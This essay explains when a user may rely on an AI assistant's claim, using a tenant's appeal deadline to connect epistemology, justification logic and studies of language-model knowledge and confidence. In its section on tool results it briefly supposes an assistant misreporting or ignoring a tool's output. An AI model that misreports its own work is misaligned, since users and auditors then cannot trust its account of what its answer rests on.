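# When a user may rely on a claim made by an AI system

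## The three conditions for relying on a claim

AI assistants answer questions about law, medicine, money and travel, and many people act on the answers. Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge and justified belief, have long asked when people may rely on what a witness tells them or on what they see themselves. Computer scientists have recently begun to state the same question formally for automated systems.

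Three conditions bear on whether a user may rely on an AI system's claim: the system should have good grounds for the claim (system-side justification), the claim should be true, and the user should have the standing to rely on it (authorisation). Any of these can fail while the others hold, and the remedy depends on which one fails.

Suppose a housing tribunal rules against a tenant. She asks an AI assistant run by a tenants' advice service how many days she has to appeal, and the assistant answers "30 days".

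### Messages, claims and assertions

A claim is a statement that can be true or false, and the same message can express different claims. The message on the tenant's screen could mean that she has 30 calendar days from the date of the ruling, 30 working days, or 30 days from the morning the ruling reached her. One of these claims may be true and the others false.

Alglave and Cousot (2026), in *Ceci n'est pas une pipe*, build this gap into a formal semantics for AI systems. They assign each message a set of candidate claims, which are all the claims it could express, and use a separate relation to pick out those the system actually asserts. Their running example is an app that helps a woman called Oma renew her passport. The app reduces two scans, one clear and one too blurred to read, to the same stored thumbnail. A message about that thumbnail could mean that the clear scan is usable or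 that the blurred one is. The definitions give a verdict on either reading, but the app's developers have to specify which one is meant.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2021) defines asserting as "the act of claiming that something is the case". *The definition of assertion* (Marsili, 2024) adds that the speaker must commit to the truth of the proposition by explicitly presenting it as true. *Assertion and Belief* (2026), a study of the kind of speaker that language models adopt, treats a person who reads aloud, teases or misspeaks as uttering words without asserting them. Likewise, if the tenant's assistant reproduces a forum post in which someone mentions 60 days, it may be showing her the post without asserting the claim.

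To assert a claim here means to put it forward as something the hearer may rely on. This definition leaves open whether a machine can make a commitment of its own. It is close to Alglave and Cousot's, in which asserting a claim means asking a user or another component to rely on it. On their account, an assertion with bad grounds is still an assertion, but it fails a later test.

### Believing, accepting and relying

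One way the tenant can respond to the answer is to believe it. Soter, in *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief*, describes belief as taking a proposition to be true in response to evidence, a largely automatic process that nobody can start at will. Accepting a proposition instead means using it as a premise in practical reasoning. A person can choose to do this, and can do it in one setting only. In Soter's example, a lawyer accepts her client's innocence in the courtroom while believing him guilty, and she need not accept it at brunch with her friends.

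Bratman's *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context* (1992) argues that practical pressures can make such context-bound acceptance reasonable, and distinguishes it from supposition and pretence. L. Jonathan Cohen raises the same issue about juries in *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992), asking whether a verdict should declare what the jurors involuntarily believe or what they voluntarily accept.

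Reliance is distinct from both attitudes. To rely on a claim is to use it as a premise in belief or action without first establishing it independently. If the tenant pencils in a date but looks up the statute before planning anything around it, she has accepted the answer for the moment but has not relied on it. If she books a solicitor for day 28 because of the answer, she has relied on it, even if she doubts it.

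Experimenters draw much the same distinction between relying on an answer and believing it. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), participants saw a question, such as what the capital of Malawi is, and the beginning of a model's answer ("It is most likely"). They then chose between using the AI's response and looking up the answer themselves later. Their choice shows what they would do with the response, which could differ from whether they believed it.

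*Trust, Reliance and the Participant Stance* argues that reliance, unlike trust, responds to practical reasons. The tenant might rely on the assistant because it is midnight and every advice office is shut, but still not trust it. Alglave (2026), in *I hope we don't do to trust what advertising has done to love*, adds that trust is the user's to grant. Designers can only try to give her justification for relying on the system.

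### System-side justification

System-side justification consists of the system's grounds for a claim: sources, derivations, the results of checks, or evidence internal to the system. The assistant has such grounds if it retrieved the section of the statute now in force and that section sets a 30-day period.

Suppose instead that the assistant retrieved a superseded version, under a notice naming the act that replaced it. The new act happens to keep the period at 30 days, so the tenant gets a true answer, but the assistant had no good grounds for giving it.

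The grounds for a claim can also lapse. In Alglave and Cousot's passport case, Oma's draft passes a readiness check, and then she edits a required field. The successful check stays in the app's working context and is still true of the old draft, but it doesn't support a claim about the new one.

Having grounds for a claim is also different from using them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification* distinguishes propositional from doxastic justification. A person has propositional justification when her evidence supports a proposition, even if she has drawn no conclusion from it. Doxastic justification requires that she hold the belief and base it on the right things. An assistant could have the current statute among its retrieved documents and still base its answer of "30 days" on patterns learned in training instead of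 on the statute.

Philosophers disagree about what justification depends on. Internalists hold that it depends only on what lies within the thinker's perspective, so two thinkers who are internally alike have justification for exactly the same beliefs. Some internalists define the internal as whatever the thinker can reach by reflection, while others include her whole mental life. In a standard case for internalism, from the philosopher Laurence BonJour, Norman is a perfectly reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence for or against his having this power. He comes to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York. BonJour judges the belief unjustified because nothing in Norman's perspective supports it.

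Externalists hold that two thinkers with identical inner lives can differ in whether their beliefs are justified, because facts outside a thinker's perspective also count. The best-known version is process reliabilism, on which a belief is justified when the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs. Its hardest case is a thinker whose inner life is identical to an ordinary person's but whom a demon deceives about everything. Her processes produce false beliefs, yet many people think she is no less justified than the ordinary person. Some reliabilists reply that justification depends on how the processes would perform in normal surroundings, while others deny that her beliefs are justified.

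An AI assistant that gives deadlines from training alone, cites nothing and is nearly always right resembles Norman. One that works from a perfect forgery of the official gazette resembles the demon's victim. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (Hila, 2024) concludes that language models nearly meet the reliabilist standard, because they pass on information whose basis people have already worked out, but fail the internalist one, because they have no reflective grasp of that basis. That failure depends on a demanding form of internalism, in which having access to grounds means understanding them. A person can still inspect a retrieved statute or a completed check, whether or not the model understands it.

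The definition of system-side justification is neutral in this dispute. For any answer, we still need to find out what information the system had and how often its method produces true answers.

### Truth, and truth by luck

The claim is true if the law gives the tenant the period stated. Excellent grounds do not guarantee this. Suppose the legislature cut the period to 14 days yesterday, with immediate effect, but the official database will show the old text until tonight. The assistant consulted the database, confirmed that it listed the section as current, and reported the text accurately. Despite these grounds, the claim is false, and a tenant who files on day 20 has missed her deadline.

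*Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (Gettier, 1963) argues against the view that knowledge is justified true belief. Gettier starts from the premise that a person can be justified in believing something false. He adds that if she is justified in believing something, correctly deduces a consequence, and accepts it on that basis, she is justified in believing the consequence too. She can therefore deduce from a justified false belief another justified belief that is true only by accident.

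In Gettier's first case, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he also has ten coins in his pocket without knowing it. In the second case, Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford. He picks a city at random and deduces that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Jones doesn't own a Ford and is driving a rented car, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Smith's conclusion is justified and true in both cases, but it isn't knowledge.

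The tenant's case would have the same structure if the notice were removed and the database were almost always up to date. The assistant would then have good grounds for treating the superseded statute as current, but that premise would be false. Its conclusion, 30 days, would be true only because the drafters of the new act did not change the number.

Philosophers have since proposed many repairs to the definition of knowledge, and critics have argued that the repairs fail, as PhilPapers' *The Gettier Problem* records. Users can decide whether to rely on a claim without settling that debate. The tenant files in time and comes to no harm. But someone who checked separately that the assistant had grounds and that its answer was true would approve the answer without noticing that the grounds were unconnected to the answer's truth. The assistant's procedure will mislead the next tenant whose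 deadline the new act did change.

### Authorisation: entitlement and permission

The tenant usually cannot see how good the assistant's grounds are or whether its answer is true. Authorisation concerns whether she is entitled to rely on the claim, and it has two parts.

Entitlement is a user's epistemic right to believe a claim, given what she knows and has no reason to doubt. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Entitlement* compares such rights with legal ones. An adult citizen of the United States has the right to vote without having earned it, whether or not she knows she has it. Epistemic rights are defeasible, meaning that contrary information, called a defeater, can remove them. For example, someone with evidence that she has taken a mind-altering drug has no right to believe that the three-foot bumble bee she sees is real. If a neighbour tells the tenant that the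 assistant gave him a wrong deadline last week, her entitlement weakens, even though the statute, the assistant's grounds and the answer have not changed.

A user has permission when a rule, a role or someone with authority allows them to act on the claim. Suppose the advice service told the tenant when she signed up not to use the assistant for deadlines. If the assistant then finds the current statute and gives the correct period, its claim is true and has system-side justification, but she still lacks permission to act on it.

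Whether she also lacks entitlement depends on what she learned from the instruction. If the service explained that the assistant often gets deadlines wrong, she has a reason to doubt this one. If the service only wants a caseworker to log every deadline for insurance, she may be right to believe the answer and still have to ring the office before acting on it.

Alglave and Cousot likewise separate authority from support. In the passport app, a message that the readiness check passed can mean only that the check passed for the current draft, not that Oma has agreed to submit the application. Her agreement needs its own message or recorded event. Their authority conditions govern what the system may do, while the tenant's permission governs what she may do with an answer. Both are kept separate from support because evidence that something is true does not give permission to act on it.

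### Entitlement, warrant and reliability in other writers

Much of this vocabulary has other uses, and "entitlement" is the most troublesome term. Fred Dretske, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his view, grounds entitlement in the fact that a responsible person cannot help forming certain beliefs, especially perceptual ones. In the most cited formulation of Tyler Burge's view, entitlement is the status of a belief that comes from a reliable competence, without reasons the believer can access. Crispin Wright uses the word within an approach centred on evidence and the thinker's own perspective. Graham and Pedersen (2020) warn in *Recent Work on Epistemic Entitlement* that Burge and Wright do not share a common project, and that the distinction between entitlement and justification is not the same as the distinction between externalism and internalism.

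*Evaluating Second-Order Bias of LLMs Through Epistemic Entitlement* (2026) draws on Wright's sense of entitlement to set conditions under which a person may accept a proposition as part of the rational background without evidence for it, so long as she has no justification for conflicting propositions.

The definition of entitlement used for the tenant is broader than Burge's. It allows entitlement to rest on reasons she has, such as knowing the assistant's record with deadlines, whereas Burge would call that justification.

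Burge uses "warrant" as the general term for two kinds of support, justification and entitlement, and a warranted belief in his sense can be false. Other philosophers use "justification" as the general term and treat entitlement as the unearned kind. The word "warrant" is best used only when discussing writers who use it themselves.

"Reliable" can describe a process or a single claim. Alvin Goldman, the chief proponent of reliabilism, calls a process reliable if it tends to produce true beliefs rather than false ones. Alglave and Cousot call an asserted claim reliable if it has passed a set of checks against the sources, the selected context and accepted domain knowledge, meaning the facts and rules that the application treats as correct. Those facts and rules may be wrong, so a claim that is reliable in their sense can be false. Here the word has Goldman's sense and describes only systems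 and processes. An assistant that gets 98 out of 100 deadlines right is reliable about deadlines, but the deadline it gives the tenant may still be wrong.

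## Stating justification and truth in epistemic logic

Epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge and belief, explains exactly why knowledge requires truth, but its standard form has no symbol for someone's grounds for knowing something. Justification logic, which grew out of a logic of mathematical proofs in the 1990s, adds one. It lets us state that the tenant's assistant has a reason for "30 days" and that the answer is false, and check that these statements do not contradict each other.

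### Knowledge as truth in every accessible world

Jaakko Hintikka's *Knowledge and Belief* (1962) analyses knowledge by means of possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. In some worlds the tenant has 30 days to appeal, and in others she has 14. A model has three parts:

- W, a non-empty set of worlds;
- R, a relation that links a world u to every world v that the agent could not rule out if u were the actual world (we write uRv and call v accessible from u);
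- V, a valuation, which fixes the worlds at which each basic claim is true.

The agent knows F at u, written KF, exactly when F is true at every world accessible from u.

Let F be the claim that the tenant has 30 days. If the assistant's information leaves open both a 30-day world and a 14-day world, F is false in the 14-day world, so KF is false. In this model, gaining information means ruling out worlds, so if the assistant then reads the statute and the text excludes the 14-day world, KF becomes true.

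Knowledge is factive if R is reflexive, meaning that every world is accessible from itself. Suppose KF is true at u. Then F is true at every world accessible from u. Since u is one of those worlds, F is true at u.

Belief has the same truth condition as knowledge but a different accessibility relation. Zhu explains in the philosophy bachelor's thesis *The Logic of Epistemic Entitlement* (2024) that, in Hintikka's view, the relation for knowledge is reflexive and transitive, while the relation for belief is serial and transitive. Seriality means that at least one world is accessible from each world, which prevents the agent from believing both F and its negation, ¬F. Because the relation for belief need not be reflexive, the worlds the agent considers possible may not include the actual world, so the agent can believe something false.

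This semantics covers belief and truth but leaves out the reason someone knows something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justification Logic* (2011) illustrates the gap with a person who knows that Abraham Lincoln was tall. If someone asks her how she knows, she will mention the books she has read and the photographs she has seen, not that he was tall in all situations compatible with her knowledge. Her reply is that there exists something that supports the claim, whereas Hintikka's condition concerns all accessible worlds.

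The omission matters for the tenant. Suppose one assistant excludes the 14-day worlds because it has read the act in force, and another excludes them because of a pattern in its training data. If the same worlds remain accessible to both, KF has the same truth value for both, and no formula built with K can distinguish the two assistants.

A related difficulty is that K makes every agent logically omniscient. An agent who knows F also knows everything that follows from F and every claim true at the same worlds as F. Mathematicians have proved both 0 = 0 and Fermat's Last Theorem, so both hold at every possible world, but a proof of the first is not a proof of the second.

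### Putting reasons into the formula

Justification logic replaces K with explicit terms for reasons. The formula t:F means that t is a justification for F. The logic gives axioms for how reasons combine but does not analyse what makes t support F, much as ordinary logic gives rules for "or" without investigating particular disjunctions.

The central axiom is application:

t:(F→G) → (s:F → [t·s]:G)

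If t is a reason for "if F, then G" and s is a reason for F, the combined reason t·s supports G. Suppose the statute (t) supports the claim that if the ruling reached the tenant on 3 March, her last day to appeal is 2 April. A delivery record (s) supports the claim that it reached her on 3 March. Together they support 2 April as her last day to appeal, and the term t·s shows that someone checking this date would have to inspect both the statute and the delivery record.

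Keeping track of reasons in this way resolves a puzzle from Alvin Goldman and Saul Kripke. A driver passes through an area full of fake barns, none of them red, and happens to look at a real red barn. Many people judge that she knows there is a red barn in front of her, because no fake is red, but that the look of a barn alone would not let her know there is a barn. In Hintikka's logic this seems impossible, since "there is a barn" follows from "there is a red barn". Justification logic keeps her two reasons separate. Let p be the look of a barn, q the sight of a red barn, and a the logical step from "red barn" to "barn". Then p supports "barn", and by application so does a·q. She knows there is a barn by reason a·q, even though the belief she holds by reason p is not knowledge.

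A second axiom, sum, allows an agent to pool reasons:

s:F → [s+t]:F and t:F → [s+t]:F

The encyclopedia compares s and t to two volumes of a reference work. If one volume justifies F, so does the pair. This axiom is awkward for an AI system because adding a defeater leaves the justification in place. Let s be the superseded statute and t the notice that a new act has replaced it. From s:F we still get [s+t]:F. Some justification logics omit sum, but even in those, s:F still holds when the notice is present.

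The basic logic consists of classical propositional logic, application and sum. It proves no formula of the form t:F by itself. To represent an agent who accepts the laws of logic, logicians add a list of constants, each a reason for an axiom. With a full enough list, every theorem has a reason whose structure follows the theorem's proof.

The factivity axiom is optional:

t:F → F

Factivity, the principle that F is true if t justifies F (written t:F), holds for mathematical proofs because a claim with a proof is true. Without factivity, t:F and ¬F can both hold, so the logic can represent fallible reasons. System-side justification needs this weaker logic, since an assistant can have excellent grounds for stating a deadline that the legislature has just changed. Adding factivity would still not turn every justified belief into knowledge, because Gettier's cases show that a belief can be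 justified and true without being knowledge.

Under another optional axiom, t:F → !t:(t:F), whenever t justifies F, a further reason !t justifies the claim that t justifies F. If t is a proof, !t can be a referee's report on it or the output of a program that checks it.

### Fitting models

Melvin Fitting's semantics (2005) joins these reasons to possible worlds. A Fitting model has the same W, R and V as before, plus an evidence function E. For each reason t and claim F, E(t,F) is the set of worlds at which t is admissible evidence for F. The encyclopedia compares such evidence to testimony that a court admits: it is relevant, but the jury has yet to decide what it proves. The truth condition is:

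t:F is true at u if and only if u is in E(t,F) and F is true at every v with uRv.

The evidence function must also respect the axioms. For application, any world in both E(t,F→G) and E(s,F) must be in E(t·s,G). For sum, any world in E(s,F) or E(t,F) must be in E(s+t,F).

The formula t:F can therefore fail in two ways. It fails if t is not evidence for F, for example because t is a document about parking permits, even if the assistant has excluded every 14-day world. It also fails if t is the right statute but parliament may have amended it, given a news report, because a 14-day world is then still accessible and F is false there. When R is reflexive, t:F implies F, by the same three steps as for knowledge.

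Zhu objects that the truth condition requires the agent to believe F and t to be relevant to F, but does not require the agent to believe F because of t. In the earlier example, the assistant retrieves the current statute but answers from its training. If the training has already excluded the 14-day worlds, t:F is true with the statute as t, even though the answer does not rest on the statute. A Fitting model therefore does not distinguish between having grounds for a claim and using them.

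### The right deadline from the wrong statute

In 1912 Bertrand Russell described a man who believes that the late Prime Minister's last name began with a B. He is right, because the late Prime Minister was Sir Henry Campbell-Bannerman. But he believes it because he thinks the late Prime Minister was Mr Balfour, so his true belief is not knowledge.

Let B be the man's true belief, w his wrong reason for it, and r the right reason, which he does not use. It seems natural to assume w:B, r:B and, because the right reason is factive, r:B → B. But the last two assumptions imply B, and if B is true, so is any conditional that ends in B, including w:B → B. The wrong reason therefore comes out factive too, which the encyclopedia calls induced factivity. Its remedy is to drop the assumption r:B and show that w:B → B no longer follows, so w was factive only because r:B was assumed.

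Artemov (2017), in *Epistemic Modeling with Justifications*, keeps both reasons in the model and sorts them instead. One set contains the reasons the agent accepts, and another contains the reasons that produce knowledge. The definitions are:

- The agent believes F if some accepted reason supports F.
- The agent knows F if some reason that is both accepted and knowledge-producing supports F.

Of the reasons w and r in Russell's case, the man accepts only w, and only r produces knowledge. Both support B, so B is true and he believes it with a justification. To show that he does not know B, Artemov considers the reasons that the man accepts and that also produce knowledge. Apart from w and r, the model contains only constants for logical axioms and whatever application builds from them, so these shared reasons are purely logical. Suppose B were false and everything else in the model stayed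 the same. Each reason would support the same claims as before, and the logical reasons would still support only truths, so none of them could support B. The man therefore does not know B.

The assistant that answers from the superseded statute is in the same position. Let w be that statute, r the new act, which kept the period, and F again the claim that the tenant has 30 days. The assistant relies on w and ignores r, which may even be among its retrieved documents. F is true, the assistant has a reason for it (w), and a good reason exists (r), but the assistant does not know F.

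If an auditor asked separately whether the assistant had used some reason and whether a good reason was available, the answer to both questions would be yes. The auditor has to ask whether the same reason meets both conditions. Artemov shows that a logic with one operator for "some accepted reason supports F" and another for "some knowledge-producing reason supports F" cannot express this requirement. In Russell's case, both operators apply to B, but the man still lacks knowledge.

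*Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) describes this kind of failure in the design of AI agents. Common frameworks don't clearly distinguish what a system has observed from what it has generated, so a claim can come to be treated as knowledge even though its justification has no connection to what makes it true. The paper calls this an architectural form of the Gettier problem.

Artemov's model specifies which reasons produce knowledge but does not explain why. In the formal version of Russell's case, the reasons w and r each support only B. Since B is true, both are factive, and they differ only because the modeller puts r, and not w, in the set of knowledge-producing reasons. In the assistant's case, someone who knows tenancy law would have to decide which reasons belong in that set.

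Égré, Marty and Renne (2014), in *Knowledge, Justification, and Reason-Based Belief*, go somewhat further by requiring every adequate reason to be veridical, meaning that everything it supports is true. On their account, a reason also supports whatever follows from the claims it supports. The superseded statute is then not an adequate reason for "30 days" because, as the assistant uses it, it also supports the false claim that the old section is still in force.

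A reason can be veridical without being adequate. Suppose the assistant reads from a copy of the statutes that nobody has updated for years, and by chance no section has changed. Everything the copy supports is true today, but an assistant that trusts it is like a driver among fake barns who happens to look at the only real one. Égré and colleagues would call such a reason veridical but not necessarily adequate. They deliberately leave adequacy undefined, but mention reliability as one possible analysis.

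Their framework also raises the problem of mixed reasons. If the assistant accepts both the old act and the new one, it knows F by Artemov's definition, since one of its accepted reasons produces knowledge. Égré and colleagues lean towards the same view. In their example, someone proves that a particular Mersenne number (a number of the form 2ⁿ − 1) is prime, and later comes to believe falsely that all Mersenne numbers are prime. She would still have her proof if she discovered the mistake.

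They concede that their view is harder to accept when bad reasons greatly outnumber good ones. Suppose someone has one sound reason to think that a department of 20 people includes a logician, and 19 mistaken ones. A stricter standard would require every reason she accepts for the claim to be adequate. The tenant's adviser might prefer this standard, because an assistant that still accepts the old act will use it again in cases where the two acts differ.

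### Reasons that conflict

Retrieved documents often disagree. Suppose the official database (t) gives 30 days and a court notice (s) gives 14. A faithful record of the assistant's grounds would contain both t:F and s:¬F.

In a Fitting model, t:F and s:¬F can't normally both be true at a world u. The first requires F to be true at every world accessible from u, and the second requires F to be false at all of them. If any world is accessible from u, F would have to be both true and false there. Both formulas can therefore be true only at a dead end, a world from which no world is accessible. The condition on accessible worlds holds trivially at a dead end, so the agent believes everything there, including contradictions.

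Égré and colleagues allow reasons to conflict as long as the agent does not accept both as adequate. Zhu wants to go further, and gives the example of a woman during the pandemic. She thinks she is unlikely to catch Covid because her vaccine is supposed to be strong, so she readily lines up for testing. She also thinks she may well catch it because the virus is highly contagious and keeps mutating, so she takes herbal capsules. Each belief has its own reason and guides some of her behaviour. Zhu treats them as partial beliefs in a claim and its negation, though one might object that "unlikely" and "may well" do not strictly contradict each other.

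Zhu's solution is to tie each reason to its own set of worlds. Ent(t,u) is the set of worlds that reason t entitles the agent to consider at u. The truth condition becomes:

t:F is true at u if and only if F is true at every v with uRv that belongs to Ent(t,u).

For the conflicting documents, let two worlds be accessible from u: v₁, where the tenant has 30 days, and v₂, where she has 14. The database picks out v₁, so Ent(t,u) = {v₁} and t:F is true. The court notice picks out v₂, so Ent(s,u) = {v₂} and s:¬F is true. No world has to make F both true and false. (The entitlement here belongs to the agent who has the reason. In the terminology used for the tenant, it would fall under system-side justification.)

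The difficulty returns when the agent combines the two reasons. Zhu requires the worlds for t·s to be in both Ent(t,u) and Ent(s,u). These sets share no worlds, so the set for t·s is empty and t·s supports every claim.

Zhu acknowledges that the basic logic permits bad reasons that support both a claim and its negation, and proposes an extension for belief that rules them out by requiring every reason to pick out at least one accessible world. Suppose t:F and s:¬F both hold. The combined reason t·s must also pick out an accessible world, which would have to lie in both the set picked out by t and the set picked out by s. F would be both true and false in that world, so the extension again excludes the pair. A system that needs to record conflicts could stay with the basic logic and avoid combining conflicting reasons, or use four justification statuses, including one for claims with support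 on both sides.

Zhu's approach also loses some of the precision that made justification logic attractive. In Zhu's system, every reason supports every theorem, so the court notice counts as a reason for every logical truth. In the acknowledgements, Zhu credits a colleague with pointing out that the system is a normal modal logic, the family that includes Hintikka's logic of knowledge.

*Subset models for justification logic* (2019) interprets reasons as sets of worlds, so t:F (t is a reason for F) is true when F holds in every world in t's set. These sets may include impossible worlds, where the laws of logic can fail, so a reason need not support every theorem. *Belief Expansion in Subset Models* (2023) uses the same semantics to model how an agent takes on new beliefs, and notes that the semantics allows new operations on reasons, such as intersection.

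### A reason for a false claim

The encyclopedia uses a model with a single, dead-end world to show that a reason can support a false claim. That is enough for the proof, but an agent in such a world believes contradictions. A model with two worlds avoids this. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the legislature cut the period to 14 days yesterday, while the official database still shows 30. Let t be the database text, which is the only basic reason in the model. The model omits the constants for logical axioms.

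- W = {u, v}. World u is the actual one, where the tenant has 14 days. At v she has 30.
- R = {(u,v), (v,v)}. From either world, only v is accessible.
- V(F) = {v}.
- E(t,F) = {u, v}. A sum of reasons is also admissible evidence for F at both worlds if one of its parts is. Nothing else is admissible evidence for anything.

The check runs as follows:

1. F is false at u, because u is not in V(F).
2. The only world accessible from u is v, and F is true at v.
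3. The reason t is admissible evidence for F at u.
4. By lines 2 and 3, t:F is true at u.
5. By lines 1 and 4, t:F → F is false at u.
6. The condition for application holds. It requires something only when a reason supports an implication, and the only claim with any support is F, which is not an implication.
7. The condition for sum holds by the definition of E.

Lines 6 and 7 confirm that this is a proper model of the basic logic. Every theorem of that logic is true throughout every such model, so line 5 shows that factivity is not a theorem. The relation R is transitive and serial, as Hintikka required for belief, and the agent has no contradictory beliefs.

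If we make R reflexive by adding the pair (u,u), u becomes accessible from itself. Since F is false at u, t:F is then false there too. On a factive reading, the assistant would have lost its justification when the legislature acted, even though the database and the answer had not changed. We would also have to find out whether the claim was true before we could say whether the assistant had grounds for it. This is a good reason to leave factivity out of the definition of system-side justification and to record truth separately.

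### Using another agent's reason

So far the formula t:F has concerned only one agent. The tenant needs to know what follows for her when the assistant has t.

Logicians have extended justification logic to several agents. In one family of models, which the encyclopedia traces to Artemov's 2006 work, all agents share the same reasons, and t:F implies that each of them knows F. These models attribute too much knowledge to the tenant, who would know the deadline as soon as any document established it, even if she had never seen the document.

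Tatiana Yavorskaya's two-agent logic gives each agent separate reasons, and one version adds an operation by which one agent verifies the other's reasons. That version would suit a caseworker who checks an AI system's answer against the statute, but not a tenant who relies on the answer without checking it.

Work on zero-knowledge proofs comes closer. In these proofs, one party convinces another that it knows something, such as a password, without revealing it. Logicians describe the result with two formulas. The verifier has a reason to believe that the prover knows F, but no reason that identifies the prover's own reason. The tenant, too, sees the assistant's answer without seeing the grounds for it. But knowledge is factive, so a reason to believe that the assistant knows F is also a reason to believe F. She can usually establish at most that the assistant has some fallible reason for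 F, and F does not follow from that.

Artemov leaves open whether agents know which reasons other agents accept and which of those reasons produce knowledge. Even a full answer would not settle whether the tenant may rely on F. None of these logics has a formula for her right to use F as a premise because the assistant has a justification t, when she has neither seen nor verified t. Logics of trust and authority add operators for such relations between agents.

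## Finding out what the system's answer rests on

Someone auditing the tenants' advice service has to identify what kind of reason t stands for in the formula t:F, though a logician can leave this open. When the assistant answers "30 days", its reason might be information stored in the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), the model's confidence in the answer, the result of a tool it ran, a document it retrieved, or the reasoning it wrote out before answering.

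### What it takes for a language model to know something

*Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) turns five philosophical definitions of knowledge into conditions for language models. In the paper, a model believes a claim if it gives the claim high confidence compared with the alternatives. A stricter notion, belief⁺, also requires the model to believe everything that follows from the claim and nothing that implies the claim is false. The table lists the five conditions, along with what philosophers and computer scientists said about the underlying definitions in a survey.

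| Definition | A model knows p when | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| True belief | p is true and the model believes⁺ p | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| Justified true belief | p is true, the model believes p, and the model or its inference is partly interpretable | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
| Knowledge as a basic notion | the model's "knowledge bank" includes p | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
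| Intellectual virtue | p is true, the model believes p, and only truthfulness motivates the belief | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Correct prediction | the model probably has true belief⁺ in p and in the relevant claims that follow from p | 60% disagreed | 36% disagreed, 31% agreed |

A model can meet some of these definitions of knowledge and fail others. Fierro and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, whether platypuses are mammals, and it answered yes. It also answered that mammals do not lay eggs and that platypuses do, which together imply that platypuses are not mammals, so it fails the true-belief condition. But when asked for a step-by-step explanation, it correctly listed fur, milk and warm blood, so it passes the condition for justified true belief. It also passes the prediction condition, because "mammals do not lay eggs" is right about nearly every mammal.

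Fierro and colleagues surveyed 105 volunteers, recruited mostly through mailing lists. About half were philosophers and 36% were computer scientists. Participants read a fictional story in which a scientist establishes that Francis Bacon wrote *Hamlet*, then rated statements about what it takes to know this, from 1 (disagree completely) to 5 (agree completely). The table counts 1 and 2 as disagreement and 4 and 5 as agreement.

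Four more questions asked about non-human knowers. Only 22% of the philosophers and 7% of the computer scientists denied that non-human entities can know things, though the question covered animals as well as machines. The philosophers were almost evenly divided on whether knowledge needs a different definition for non-humans (33% for a different one, 30% for the same one), while the computer scientists leaned towards a different one (44% to 34%). The two groups disagreed more about language models. Among the philosophers, 54% said that models do not have knowledge now and 11% said that they do, compared with 31% and 34% of the computer scientists. 24% of the philosophers and 55% of the computer scientists said that models could have knowledge in theory. The sample included only about 38 computer scientists, so a three-point gap among them amounts to one person.

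The two most popular definitions of knowledge, justified true belief and intellectual virtue, both require an auditor to ask how the model arrived at its answer. Fierro and colleagues list four things that might count as a model's justification: training data that someone can trace the answer to, a written derivation, citations, and a well-calibrated probability. They leave open which of these are valid.

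### Stored information

If the assistant answers without retrieving anything, its answer comes from its weights. It may have stored the period from a copy of the statute in its training data, much as a lawyer remembers a deadline but not where she read it. Researchers often test for stored facts by having a model complete a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is". One correct completion proves little, because a model may complete that sentence with "Berlin" but complete "The city which is the capital of Germany is called" with "Hamburg".

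Better tests vary the wording and check facts that follow from the claim. Attribution methods estimate which training texts contributed to an answer. Researchers can also study the model's internal computation for signs that it recalled a fact instead of guessing. Fierro and colleagues also suggest checking whether the model's internal states distinguish reliable training texts from unreliable ones.

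Even a perfect trace would only show where "30 days" came from. The source could be a forum post, or a statute that parliament replaced after the training data ended. An auditor would still have to look up the current law.

### Confidence

Researchers measure a model's confidence by asking it for a number, by reading off the probability it gives to the words of its answer, or by sampling several answers and counting how many agree. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, tested whether confidence measured in these ways responds to evidence as it should. Their standard comes from Bayesian epistemology, which treats belief as a matter of degree. Evidence E supports a hypothesis H, given background knowledge θ, exactly when

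P(H | E, θ) > P(H | θ).

Irrelevant evidence should leave the probability unchanged, and evidence against H should lower it.

Kim and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o questions with different kinds of evidence added to the prompt. Good evidence raised the models' confidence, as the standard requires. Irrelevant evidence, which should have made no difference, lowered GPT-3.5's average stated confidence on science questions from 85% to 71%. On mathematical word problems, a misleading solution raised GPT-3.5's stated confidence from 74% to 93%, while its share of correct answers fell from 8% to 2%.

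The researchers also supplied explanations that reached the right answer by luck, such as a guess or a vague memory. With these, GPT-3.5's accuracy on science questions rose from 67% to 85%, but its stated confidence hardly changed. When the researchers measured confidence by word probabilities or repeated sampling, lucky explanations tended to raise it, just as good evidence did. A confident answer may therefore be right only by luck, as in the cases Gettier described.

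Both models are now old, and newer ones may respond to evidence better. But even an ideal model's confidence level, like the operator K, would not identify any particular reason, so an auditor would have no document or step to check. The usefulness of a confidence level depends on how often answers given at that level are true.

### Tool results

Suppose the assistant runs a date calculator, enters 3 March and 30 days, and gets 2 April. If the service keeps a log of the program, the inputs and the output, an auditor can run the calculation again. This makes a tool result easier to inspect than the other things an answer might rest on.

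However, it establishes only that this program returned this output for these inputs. If the assistant entered the date of the ruling instead of the date the ruling reached the tenant, the deadline would be wrong even though the arithmetic was correct. The program could also be faulty, or the assistant could misreport or ignore the result. The auditor therefore has to check the calculation, compare the inputs with the tenant's papers, and compare the output with the answer on her screen.

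### Whether cited pages support the claims

A retrieved document can be a strong ground for an answer because anyone can compare the two. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes citations of sources that do not exist from those of real sources that do not support the claim. Anyone who clicks on a dead link will notice it, but a page that does not support the claim can look convincing until someone reads it.

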